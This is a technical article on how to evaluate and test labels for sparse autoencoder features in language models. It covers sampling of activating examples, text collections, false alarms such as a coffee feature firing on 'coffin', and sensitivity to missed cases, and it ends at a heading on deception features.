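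A peak like this can ruin a sample. Cutting 10 million tokens into passages of 256 gives about 39,000 passages, each with one marker. If a feature fires on every marker and, more weakly, on 10,000 ordinary tokens, about 80% of its firings are on markers, and its top examples are all beginnings of texts. Sampling across the whole range of strengths doesn't help much. With five examples from each quarter of the firings, ranked by strength, about 16 of the 20 would still be markers.

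The remedy is to discard activations on the marker and recompute the maximum. Paulo and colleagues discarded them for Gemma after hearing that the autoencoders had not been trained on that token. However, a peak on the marker doesn't prove that the rest of the label is wrong. When Ronge and colleagues steered with the monetary feature and with one for weight loss, the output often fitted the labels, though it was somewhat more erratic than with other features.

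### The text collection

The best-known warning about relying on one collection of text comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which predates sparse autoencoders for language models. The paper examined single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and reported historical events. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have found a clear pattern and given the neuron the wrong meaning.

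Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the sets picked at random. But they also both found one in 82% of the sets that most strongly activated randomly chosen directions in the model's activity, which nobody would expect to mean anything. Across four collections of sentences, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

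Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how sentences are arranged in the model's activation space. Sentences from each collection occupy their own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be near each other and to have something in common, so a shared theme among top examples is weak evidence that the direction represents that theme. They advise testing an interpretation on several collections.

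Unlike BERT neurons, sparse autoencoder features do not fire on most text, so if a feature never fires on a collection, the labeller at least knows that the collection is no use for labelling it. How many features this affects depends on the text and the length of the passages. On Paulo and colleagues' web text, 15% of Gemma 2 9B features never fired when the passages were 256 tokens long, but only 5% never fired when they were 1,024 tokens long, as in training. With text closer to the training data, the figure was 1% even at 256 tokens.

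The passages also affect the features that do fire. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored labels for features of Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured what share of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between features, with 1 meaning that a feature kept its score whatever they changed. For detection, which was the most stable score overall, the results were:

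| What changed | Pythia 160M | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The text collection | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The random draw of activating examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The model writing the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

So the choice of passages mattered more than the choice of model to write the label. Some change in a feature's score between collections is legitimate, since a feature for code should do badly on Wikipedia, but that doesn't explain changes between two draws from the same collection. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance. The mean detection score on Pythia hid these changes, staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections, which included web text, Wikipedia and code.

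The study used one judge, one layer per model and at most 267 features in each condition, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Its advice is easy to follow, though. Anyone who reports a score should name the collection, say how many examples they used and how they chose them, and repeat the random draw. A value below 0.5 on the measure in the table counts as poor. Van der Ben and colleagues found that labels stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot, so checking that repeated draws give similar wording is not enough.

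### How strong the examples should be

An invented feature illustrates how each way of drawing passages affects the label. Of its 10,000 firings, 300 are on the word "espresso", with an average strength of 9. The other 9,700 are on various other things people order at a counter, with an average strength of 2. All the "espresso" firings are stronger than any of the others.

| How the examples are chosen | Expected "espresso" examples | Chance of having none |
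|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | 20 | 0% |
| 20 at random from all firings | 0.6 | 54% |
| 5 from each quarter of the firings, ranked by strength | 0.6 | 53% |
| 20 at random, weighted by strength | 2.4 | 7% |
| The 10 strongest, plus 5 from each quarter | 10.6 of 30 | 0% |

A label written only from the passages that activate the feature most strongly would be "espresso", which covers 3% of its firings. A label written from a random sample of its firings would probably be "things ordered at a counter", which better describes when the feature fires but doesn't identify what activates it most strongly.

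Paulo and colleagues found both kinds of failure in real features. For one feature, the label written from the top examples was about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range showed that the feature also fires on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the broader label raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the explainer wrote a clear label about food and leftovers when given the top examples, but a confused one about prepositions, articles and possession when given random examples. The first label had a detection score of 0.89 and the second 0.54.

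Labels written only from the top examples did worse on average in tests that covered all activation strengths. They were better at ruling out passages on which the feature doesn't fire, but they missed more of the passages on which it does, especially those on which it fires weakly. This problem would not have shown up in a test that used only strongly activating passages. Top examples are still a reasonable choice for someone who wants a short name for a feature's clearest cases and doesn't plan to draw conclusions from the feature not firing.

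Drawing equally from strength bands is meant to show the whole range. Kim and colleagues divided each feature's examples on Neuronpedia into four bands and took five from each. The table suggests why Paulo and colleagues got very similar scores from random draws and from bands. If each band holds the same number of firings, an equal draw from the bands has the same expected make-up as a random draw, but varies less by chance. Bands of equal width give a quite different mix. If strengths run from 0 to 10 and each band is 2.5 wide, the "espresso" firings would supply most or all of the top band, and so about five of the 20 examples. Readers can't tell which kind of band was used if a method description mentions only "strength bands".

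The choice of passages can also confuse a comparison of explainers. Kim and colleagues treat agreement among three models' labels as a sign that a label is reliable. But Llama wrote its labels from the banded examples, while the other two models' labels came from Neuronpedia, where the models had received different inputs. Disagreement among the labels may therefore come from the inputs rather than the models.

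Weighting the sample by activation strength is useful for finding out what a feature contributes to the reconstruction, since the contribution is proportional to the activation. The "espresso" firings are 3% of the total by number but 12% by summed strength. However, weighting makes weak firings rarer in the sample, and these often show that a label is too narrow.

The mixed design in the last row of the table is probably the best default. It shows the explainer both what the feature responds to most and the range of text it fires on. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this design, with separate sets of articles for writing and testing labels, each containing about 500,000 tokens. A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens would fire about 500 times in each set, which is plenty for 30 examples, but a feature a hundred times rarer would fire only about five times.

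### Showing where the feature is silent

These designs give the explainer no guidance on what to leave out of a label. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that gives the explainer ten random phrases on which the feature fires and ten on which it doesn't, and asks it to describe what appears only in the first ten. This should discourage labels so broad that they fit any text, such as the one about prepositions.

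Random passages on which a feature is silent do little to correct finer mistakes in its label. For example, one of EleutherAI's features fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, ten silent passages of 32 tokens have about a 3% chance of containing it at all, so the explainer would almost never see that the feature is silent on "bus stop". Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for counterexamples among features with similar decoder directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes such counterexamples in its tests of labels, using passages on which a similar feature fires and the feature in question doesn't. A labeller could also show the explainer passages like these, provided that the test uses different ones.

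Where each passage is cut also matters. In that study, each example ended at the token on which the feature fired and included up to 32 tokens before it. This suits a feature that responds to what has already appeared. But if a feature fires just before the name of a capital city, the cut removes what the passages have in common before the explainer receives them.

### A test of labels from five examples

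*How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* (2026) shows how poor labels can be when they are written from only a few of a feature's strongest examples. The experiment used 40 randomly chosen features, each with at least 15 recorded examples, from an autoencoder with about 262,000 features, trained on layer 41 of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each label from the feature's five strongest examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the label on the examples ranked sixth to fifteenth, mixed with passages from other features.

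The mean detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance. On the embedding test, the firing passages were on average only 0.01 to 0.02 closer to the label in cosine similarity than the other passages. For about 40% of the labels, the firing passages were further from the label than the other passages.

For example, the label for feature 62551 described parts of the word "Redbubble", or common function words, in instructions for using Redbubble, a website that prints users' designs on products. The three strongest examples were about making money there, but the fourth looked like the question-and-answer page of a shop selling honey. The seventh was a note about software fixes, and the eighth was an encyclopedia-style article about Veerappan, an Indian bandit. The fourth example was one of the five that the labelling model had seen, so the label did not fit all the examples it was based on.

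Forty features from one layer are too small a sample to conclude that Gemma's features have no meaning or that labels in general are worthless. With 20 passages per test, a label no better than a coin flip would often score anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, so the scores can't rank individual features. The average score for each labelling method is more reliable because it is based on about 800 judgements.

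The split is a more serious problem, and the post calls it inadequate. Labels came from the top of the ranking and the test from further down, so every test passage was weaker than every passage used for the label. Rank is also a poor guide to strength. For a feature that fires 10,000 times, the fifteenth example is still in the top 0.15%, but for one with only 15 recorded firings it is the weakest. A fairer test would shuffle the 15 examples before dividing them, or use every third one for the label. If scores then rose well above chance, the top-only sample was the cause of the low scores, but if they stayed low, the features themselves would be the more likely cause.

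The silent passages are questionable too. They came from the examples of other features, and the post describes no check that the feature being tested was silent on them. If a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, evenly spread, it has about a 10% chance of firing somewhere in a passage of 100 tokens. Some of the judge's apparent errors could therefore have been correct answers. Counting them as errors would lower the scores a little, but probably not all the way to chance from 0.74, which Paulo and colleagues report as a typical detection score.

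### Labels from translated activity

The experiment's original purpose was to try a different source of evidence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The verbalizer turns an activity vector into a written description, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed vector is close to the original.

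Unlike a sparse autoencoder's intermediate step, this one is ordinary text, so nobody has to label it. The descriptions became more informative over training in three Claude models, and Anthropic used them to audit one of these, Claude Opus 4.6, before its release. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or interpretable. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on the layer, so even a recurring theme needs independent confirmation.

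Such a tool can label a feature in two ways. Neuronpedia feeds the feature's own vector to the verbalizer, a method it calls "super unscientific". This takes little compute and needs no passages, but the verbalizer learned to describe whole states of the model, not the direction of a single feature. The 2026 experiment instead took the model's activity at the point in each of the five top examples where the feature was strongest, had the verbalizer describe it, and asked another model to summarize the five descriptions.

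These labels scored no better than the ordinary ones. For feature 62551, the method gave a label about online product listings and selling guides, which fits the honey shop and Redbubble but not the software note or the bandit. The method had changed the form of the evidence but still used the same five passages. Dozens of features may also be active at a token, and the verbalizer describes their combined result, so a summary can easily pick up something that belongs to other features. Many of the labels were about truncated phrases and incomplete syntax, which could fit a great many features because a language model is predicting the next token at almost every point in a text.

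Anthropic's interpretability team expects to rely more on inspecting internal activity, because more capable models may put less of their thinking into words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that read a model's activity directly. Those techniques are for monitoring whole models. A translated description used as a feature label has to meet a stricter standard, because it must be right about one component among the many active at a token. For now, such a description is best treated as a hypothesis to test on passages that were not used to produce it.

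## Testing for false alarms: does the feature follow a concept, a word or a string of letters?

A feature that represents references to coffee should not fire on texts unrelated to coffee. To test this, it helps to use unrelated texts that resemble the feature's examples in some other way, such as a text about a funeral that contains the word "coffin", which shares the letters "coff" with "coffee". If the feature fires on such a text, that is a false alarm, and it usually gives a good idea of what the feature follows instead. Most texts about funerals would make a poor test, because almost any feature is inactive on almost any text.

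### Writing texts that could prove a label wrong

Testing starts with the exact tokens on which the feature fires, rather than the subject of the passages. These tokens may share a string of letters, be a single word used in several senses, or follow the same phrase. Any of these patterns could explain the firing instead of the concept in the label. A minimal pair tests this alternative explanation against the label. It consists of two texts that differ in one respect, chosen so that the two explanations predict different results.

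Ronge and colleagues give a neat example from layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B. The label of feature 17320 describes topics related to coffee, including its origins. The feature fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". A feature for the names of coffee-growing regions would have fired both times, so this pair counts against that rival. (The appendix does appear to highlight part of "Ethiopia" on its own, so the rival may still be right about some countries.)

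Each text should be a separate input, because the model's activity at a token depends on everything before it. If "coffee" appears earlier in the same passage as "coffin", a feature may fire on "coffin" because of the coffee. Tests of spelling should include capitalized words and words in mid-sentence, since the tokenizer may split "Coffin" and "coffin" into different tokens. It also helps to record how strongly the feature fires on the test word compared with a clear example of the label, ignoring any activity on the start-of-text marker.

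A single strong false alarm is enough to show that the label is incomplete, but the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence that it is complete. A feature that fires on half of all texts of some kind would still be silent on four random ones about 6% of the time. Testing twenty texts is more informative, since a feature that fires on 14% of such texts would be silent on all twenty only about 5% of the time.

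### Four labels and their rivals

Ronge and colleagues describe four features whose labels fail in this way. The pairs of texts below are invented, and each isolates the difference that matters in one of these cases. The feature should fire on neither text if its label is right, but should fire on the first if the rival explanation is right.

| Feature | Label | Rival hypothesis | Deciding pair |
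|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 29, 30028 | References to coffee | The letters "coff" | "They lowered the coffin" / "They lowered the casket" |
| Layer 18, 6893 | The word "Morocco" and related concepts | The letters "mor" | "He ate the last morsel" / "He ate the last crumb" |
| Layer 18, 14711 | Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure" in any sense | "She corrected the exposure of the photo" / "She corrected the colour of the photo" |
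| Layer 18, 7546 | Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Whatever follows "cup of" or "drank" | "A cup of poison" / "A drum of poison" |

The clearest case is the layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee". In a passage about coffeeshops and coffins, it fired on the token "coff" in both words. It didn't fire in an ordinary paragraph about a barista, which contains the word "coffee". Ronge and colleagues explain that "coffee" is a token of its own, so the paragraph has no separate "coff" for the feature to fire on.

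They also suppressed this feature while the model continued a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Normally the model wrote "coffin", but with a steering coefficient of −20 it wrote "casket". The continuation still described a burial and only the word changed, as one would expect if the feature follows letters. But this was a single continuation, and even mild steering with other features changed the wording of the model's answers. Suppressing a few unrelated features by the same amount would have shown how often "coffin" becomes "casket" anyway.

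The Morocco feature fired on words such as "morsel" and "morals". However, the test passage was about a man called Morrison who loves mornings in Morocco, so a feature for the country might have fired on later words like "morsel" because Morocco had already been mentioned. Testing each word in a separate input would rule this out. It's also not clear which letters matter, because Ronge and colleagues mention "mor" in one place and tokens containing just "or" in another. Testing "orchard" as well as "morsel" would help, since "orchard" contains "or" but not "mor".

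Their steering evidence for this feature is mixed. Amplifying the feature changed the model's example of a North African country from Algeria to Morocco, which fits the label. With the prompt "My day starts", amplifying it produced "in the morning" and then more mornings, with no mention of Morocco. That fits a feature that follows the letters "mor", but "in the morning" is a natural way to continue the sentence anyway, so a prompt where words with "mor" are unlikely would be a better test.

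The exposure feature is harder to interpret. It fired on "exposure" in a passage about loud noise, new ideas and a photographer's camera settings. Suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from an answer about photography, so the feature seems to follow the word whatever its sense. But suppressing it also changed an answer about chemistry experiments from one about protective glasses to general advice on handling chemicals. The original answer didn't contain the word "exposure", so if that change wasn't chance, the feature is also related to hazards. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature combines several concepts, the label is wrong or the steering failed. One could test the first possibility with texts about danger without the word, such as "the workers breathed in asbestos for years".

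The drinks feature follows a phrase instead of a word. It fired on what came after "cup of" or "drank", including poison, and did not fire on "coffee" alone. Four texts would test this further: a cup of coffee, a sack of coffee, a cup of poison and a drum of poison. The substance should affect the feature most if its label is right, and the container should if it follows the phrase. The two results so far favour the phrase. Ronge and colleagues consider this feature too dependent on context for a human to interpret, at least with its present label. That seems too pessimistic, because "the thing someone is drinking" is an ordinary concept that covers the poison too.

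### The coffee feature that passed

Feature 9463 at layer 18, whose activation rose with each level of the specificity scale, came out much better. Each level had four sentences:

| Level | Intended relation to coffee | Examples of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Vacuum energy, Mesopotamian irrigation, polar ice, beetles |
| 1 | Vague | A café that sells pastries and tea, bistros, a bakery |
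| 2 | Loose | Someone choosing a latte, espresso, macchiato or frappé |
| 3 | Clear | Dark-roast coffee, an espresso shot, cold brew |

The results on this scale are evidence against the feature being a pure spelling detector. It fired more strongly on the level 2 sentences than on those at level 1, even though no level 2 sentence contains the letters "coff". But three of the four level 3 sentences do contain those letters, so spelling could explain part of the final rise. The scale also doesn't test unrelated words that are spelled like "coffee", since every level 0 sentence is remote from coffee in both meaning and spelling. A feature could therefore get a perfect result on this scale and still fire on the word "coffin".

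The translations are better evidence. Ronge and colleagues had another model translate their barista paragraph into German and Japanese, and native speakers checked the translations. The feature fired on and around the coffee terms in both languages. Some German terms, such as "Cappuccino", are the same in English, but "Kaffee" doesn't contain "coff", and the Japanese text uses a different script. So the feature doesn't just detect a string of English letters.

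Steering with the coffee feature works as its label suggests, and it deserves its reputation as the well-behaved example, but it also seems to respond to spelling. In the appendix's list of test phrases for this feature, the "off" in "Coffin" appears to be highlighted, as do the "efe" in "Covfefe" and the "ffe" in a nonsense string containing "coffee". Ronge and colleagues describe the feature as firing on coffee terms and on the tokens that make up those terms, whatever the context.

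How much that matters depends on the strength and frequency of the false alarms, and the list gives no numbers for either. Suppose that, in a million tokens of text, the feature fires on 50 because of coffee and on one because of a coffin. The label would be right for about 98% of the firings. That would be accurate enough for finding passages about coffee, but not for claiming that the feature represents only the concept of coffee, especially if "Coffin" activates it as strongly as "espresso".

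### Why ordinary scores overlook close cases

A detection test is unlikely to reveal that a feature labelled "coffee" also fires on passages about coffins. If 5 of the 100 passages on which the feature fires are about coffins, a judge using the label will reject those five, and the score on a balanced test of 200 passages will fall by only 2.5 percentage points.

The opposite error is a label that is too broad, such as "drinks" for a feature that fires only on coffee. Technically, this error produces misses, because the feature doesn't fire on tea or wine, which the label covers. But finding it also requires texts that closely resemble the feature's examples, and scores based on random texts reveal it even less well.

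Here is an invented case. The judge sees 100 passages on which the coffee feature fires and 100 on which it doesn't. With the label "drinks", it accepts 95 of the firing passages and rejects 98 of the silent ones when these are random, so it is right 96.5% of the time. If the silent passages are instead all about tea and wine, it rejects only 10 of them, and its accuracy falls to 52.5%, barely better than a coin flip. The more precise label "coffee" might do as follows:

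| Label | Firing passages accepted | Random silent passages rejected | Tea and wine passages rejected | Accuracy with random passages | Accuracy with tea and wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 95 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 96.5% | 52.5% |
| Coffee | 90 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 94.5% | 90% |

The random test gives the wrong label, "drinks", the higher score. That label gains slightly by matching passages that activate the feature but only hint at coffee, and its breadth barely lowers its score because random texts are rarely about drinks. An automatic procedure that keeps the higher-scoring label would therefore choose "drinks". In a collection with three passages about tea or wine for every one about coffee, that label would accept 270 tea or wine passages for every 95 about coffee, so about a quarter of the drinks passages it picked out would activate the feature.

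A score has recall bias when it rewards a label for covering the texts where a feature fires but hardly penalises it for covering other texts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) traces this problem to the automatic score that Bills and colleagues proposed in 2023, under which the label "stop" did well for a feature that fires only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The paper warns that the problem gets worse in larger autoencoders, whose features are more specific.

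Sometimes no passage in the text collection can show that a label is too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a hypothetical feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the collection, the labeller will probably write "the word Tom", and that label will get a perfect score on more passages from the same collection. The mistake can be found only by testing the label on new text where "Tom" appears without "Hello".

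That paper also includes a mechanical check that compares a feature's firings with the matches of a regular expression, which is a search pattern that a computer can match exactly. Language models wrote the regular expressions from the labels of some features. About half of these features had near-perfect labels, with F1 scores of at least 99.5%, and the rest had labels that were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal and suits only labels that can be written as search patterns, so it is of little use for a label such as "regret". For the half that passed, it is good evidence that the feature follows a pattern in the wording and that the label describes this pattern correctly.

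### Finding the close cases automatically

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, addressed recall bias by changing the silent examples. They chose sentences similar to those that activate the feature, rather than drawing them at random. For the coffee feature, these would include sentences about tea and wine. Such sentences were better than random ones at showing that a label is wrong, and they exposed biases in existing labelling methods.

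The same researchers split each label into structured components, so that a feature with more than one meaning no longer has to fit under one broad phrase. They also refined labels repeatedly, exploring alternatives in a tree instead of accepting the first attempt. Both changes improved the labels. In the invented example above, these changes should make it easier for a labeller to move from "drinks" to "coffee", because the close cases give a reason to prefer the narrower label.

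Close cases can also come from the autoencoder itself, in passages that activate a neighbour, meaning a feature with a similar decoder direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests each feature on up to 50 passages where it fires, 50 random passages where it is silent, and up to 50 where it is silent but a neighbour fires. Keeping the two kinds of silent passage separate is sensible, because the gap between their results shows how much of the label's success depends on easy cases.

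McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, points out that testing on close sentences penalises a label that covers too many texts, whereas testing on texts from a particular neighbouring feature shows whether the label distinguishes the two features.

Neither method is likely to find the sentences about coffins. A sentence about a burial isn't close in meaning to one about espresso, and because the feature fires on it, it would never be used as a silent example. One could ask a language model to write counterexamples, but EleutherAI notes that a model may write only obvious ones. For the "stop" feature, it might produce texts with "don't" but none with "won't". For now, it still helps to have a person look at the tokens and think of words like "coffin".

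Generated texts can still refute a label with little effort. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that had been labeled as third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which turned out to fire on the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label fit every example but did not help predict where the feature fires. Comparing "She hates the film" with a film title containing "Hates" would test whether the feature fires only in titles or wherever the word appears.

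### A good feature under the wrong label

A false alarm can also be a sign that a feature tracks something its label misses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from a front page. For each task, they looked for the features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, then had a language model label the top one. They did this partly to find features that fit a task well in a way their labels don't explain.

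Suppose a feature labelled "names of researchers" separated texts about Italians from other texts with an AUC of 0.99. This means that if we picked one text of each kind at random, the feature would score the one about Italians higher about 99% of the time. Judged by its label, the feature would seem to raise a false alarm whenever it fired on an Italian who isn't a researcher. A user might then dismiss it as noisy, even though it is excellent at detecting texts about Italians.

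The score would show that the feature separates the two groups of texts, but a feature for Italian-sounding names might do this just as well as one for Italy. A feature for names might also explain the original label, if the labeller happened to see lists of authors with Italian names. Comparing texts about Italian researchers, Finnish researchers, Italian footballers and Finnish footballers would separate nationality from profession. Adding texts about Rome that mention no people would then separate the country from the names.

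A wrong label of this kind can lead researchers to discard a useful feature. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank features by how relevant their labels seemed to a task, to drop the irrelevant ones. This worked for spotting the phrase "living room" in translated text, where keeping only the feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" raised the AUC by 0.024 over using eight features. In the invented Italian case, the same procedure might well drop the best feature because of its label.

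### Where the mistake lies

Ronge and colleagues argue that features for "coff" and "mor" undermine the claim that sparse autoencoders extract interpretable features, because the goal was to find human concepts, not strings of characters. This is a fair objection to anyone who presents all features as concepts. But a feature that follows letters may have been mislabelled, may be a failure of the autoencoder, or may accurately reflect the model, and each case calls for a different response.

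It is easiest to check whether the labeller is at fault. One can change the label to "the token 'coff'" and run the test again on new texts. If the new label predicts the firings well, only the description was wrong. This is probably what happened with the coffee feature at layer 29. Another feature, at layer 1 of the same model, has the label "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". The labeller's examples evidently included both kinds of text, but it still described two subjects instead of the letters they share.

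If the model represents two things differently but the feature merges them, the error comes from the autoencoder. One could test for this by training a linear probe on the model's activations at the token in question. If the probe separates photographic exposure from exposure to chemicals but no feature does, the autoencoder has lost a distinction present in the model. Hedging, which mixes concepts that tend to occur together, probably doesn't explain why a coffee feature fires on "coffin", since coffee and coffins seldom come up in the same text.

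The third possibility is that the model itself represents spelling at that point. Llama produces text one token at a time, and layer 29 is the third from last of its 32 layers, shortly before the model outputs the next token. A feature for a particular token is quite plausible there. It would be more surprising at layer 18, where one might expect more abstract content.

A feature that fires on the first part of a split word may also reflect the model's prediction of the rest, since a language model processes text from left to right. If the software splits "Morocco" after "Mor", the feature may fire there because the model predicts "Morocco", even if the word turns out to be "Morrison". Changing the preceding text tests this. If the feature fires more on "Mor" after "They flew to" than after "His surname is", it is following the model's prediction of the country. If it fires equally in both,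 the letters are the better explanation.

When a label is abstract, it is harder to predict which words might make the feature fire. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) start from features that seem to represent reasoning because they fire more on reasoning than on other text. They use a simplified mathematical analysis to show how a sparsity penalty can favour stable cues that accompany reasoning over reasoning itself, which is much more varied. Their tests include inserting tokens to see whether these alone make the feature fire, and having a language model search for counterexamples. For example, if a "reasoning" feature fires on a recipe once "therefore" and "wait" are inserted, it is following those words and not reasoning.

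## Testing for misses: does the feature fire wherever its label says it should?

A feature that raises no false alarms can still miss most of what its label describes. Its recorded examples don't show this, because it fired on every one of them. Suppose a model reads 1,000 harmful requests and the feature fires on only 300 of them. Its top 20 examples will all be harmful requests, just as they would be if it had fired on all 1,000.

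A detection test rarely reveals misses either, because the passages where the feature doesn't fire are usually picked at random and so almost never include a harmful request. Testers therefore need to choose texts that fit the label without looking at whether the feature fires on them.

### Writing new texts from old examples

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, get such texts from a language model. Their test has three steps:

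1. Run two million tokens of ordinary text through the model and collect 15 passages on which the feature fires. Ten are the strongest, and the other five come from a random draw that favours strong firings. Cut each passage down to the firing token and ten tokens on either side.
2. Mark the firing tokens, show the passages to a second language model (GPT-4.1-mini), and ask for ten new texts that keep what the examples share and vary only in the ways the examples vary.
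3. Run the new texts through the original model and count how many make the feature fire. If seven do, the feature's sensitivity is 0.7.

The model that writes the texts is never given a label. If it wrote them from a label and the feature did not activate, the cause could be either the feature or a label that was too broad. In early trials, adding automatic labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which Tian and colleagues attributed to labels that were too general.

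Someone checking a particular label needs to know about both faults, so it makes sense to run the test twice, once with texts written from the examples and once with texts written from the label alone:

| Texts written from the examples | Texts written from the label | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most fire | Most fire | The label fits |
| Most fire | Few fire | The label is too broad |
| Few fire | Few fire | The feature has gaps, or its pattern is hard to imitate |
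| Few fire | Most fire | The writer misread the examples |

### How many features miss

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 features that passed their filters had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the label score (0.24), so a good label score is weak evidence that a feature has few misses.

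The fault could lie with the generated texts rather than the feature. To check, human annotators compared new texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples. The figure was 83% for 24 passages that had activated it. With so few passages, the second figure could easily be 65% or 95%, but only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated to the examples.

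Some misses are still artefacts of how the texts were written. Eight features with high label scores didn't fire on any of their ten texts. Three of them may have failed because the texts opened with the words meant to activate the feature, leaving no context before them. About 30% of the generated texts had five tokens or fewer before those words, and these texts failed more often. Asking the writer for a lead-in sentence would probably fix this.

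The filters are a bigger concern. Tian and colleagues dropped features with fewer than 15 examples, and those that stopped firing on more than a tenth of their own examples when the passages were shortened. The second rule is reasonable, since a feature that needs a page of context will look insensitive on a 21-token excerpt. But together the rules removed 79% of the sample, and they favour simple, common features. In a separate set of 112 smaller autoencoders, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the second filter and 0.98 after. The 6% therefore applies only to the fifth of features that are easiest to test, and the share among the rest could be higher or lower.

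### What ten texts can establish

Ten texts give only a rough figure for any one feature:

| Texts that fire, out of 10 | 95% interval for the true sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 2 | 3% to 56% |
| 5 | 19% to 81% |
| 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

A feature that scores 2 out of 10 might miss nearly everything, or it might fire on more than half of the texts it should. The intervals also assume the texts are independent, but the writer produced all ten in one reply, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

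The finding about the whole group is more reliable. If all 1,347 features really fired on 87% of similar texts, about seven would score 0.5 or less by chance, and practically none would score 0.2 or less. So chance doesn't explain why 82 features scored 0.5 or less and 23 scored 0.2 or less, although it may explain why a particular feature is among the 82. Writing more texts for a single feature gives a more precise estimate. If the feature fires on 20 out of 100 texts, the interval narrows to between 13% and 29%.

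### Width, active features and paraphrases

Wider autoencoders had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.85 to 0.87 in Gemma Scope autoencoders with a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000. We would expect this if absorption causes many of the misses, because wider autoencoders have more specific features that can fire in place of the general ones. At a given width, autoencoders with more active features per token had higher sensitivity. Both trends held when Tian and colleagues corrected for how often the features fire.

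Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion with a different test. They took texts on which a feature was active, had them paraphrased, and counted how often the feature was still active. Their autoencoders, trained on the small model GPT-2, keep only the K strongest features on each input. Huang and colleagues varied the width and K separately, and measured the average sensitivity of the less common features:

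| | Lowest setting | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features K (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Here the autoencoder's width hardly mattered, but raising K, the number of features it keeps active, made sensitivity worse. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the cutoff between the features it keeps and those it discards. When K is large, many features sit just above the cutoff, and a small change in wording can push them below it. In one example, a feature ranked last of the 128 kept. After a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content, it ranked 155th, so the autoencoder discarded it.

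The two studies differ too much for either to refute the other. Huang and colleagues averaged each text into a single vector before measuring, and their "rare" features are active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, which would be very common in Gemma Scope. Their widest GPT-2 autoencoder is also much narrower than the narrowest one in the Gemma Scope comparison. When they went from about 16,000 to 65,000 features on Gemma 2 9B and kept K at 64, sensitivity did fall slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647. For now, measuring sensitivity for the autoencoder in use is safer than predicting it from either trend.

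A paraphrase test is also stricter than the test of Tian and colleagues, which uses new texts modelled on a feature's examples. The feature that fires on the letters "coff" would pass their test, because the new texts would contain those letters. It would fail a paraphrase test as soon as "casket" replaced "coffin". A feature that fires on imitations but not on paraphrases is probably responding to wording rather than meaning.

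### Deception features in a game of lies

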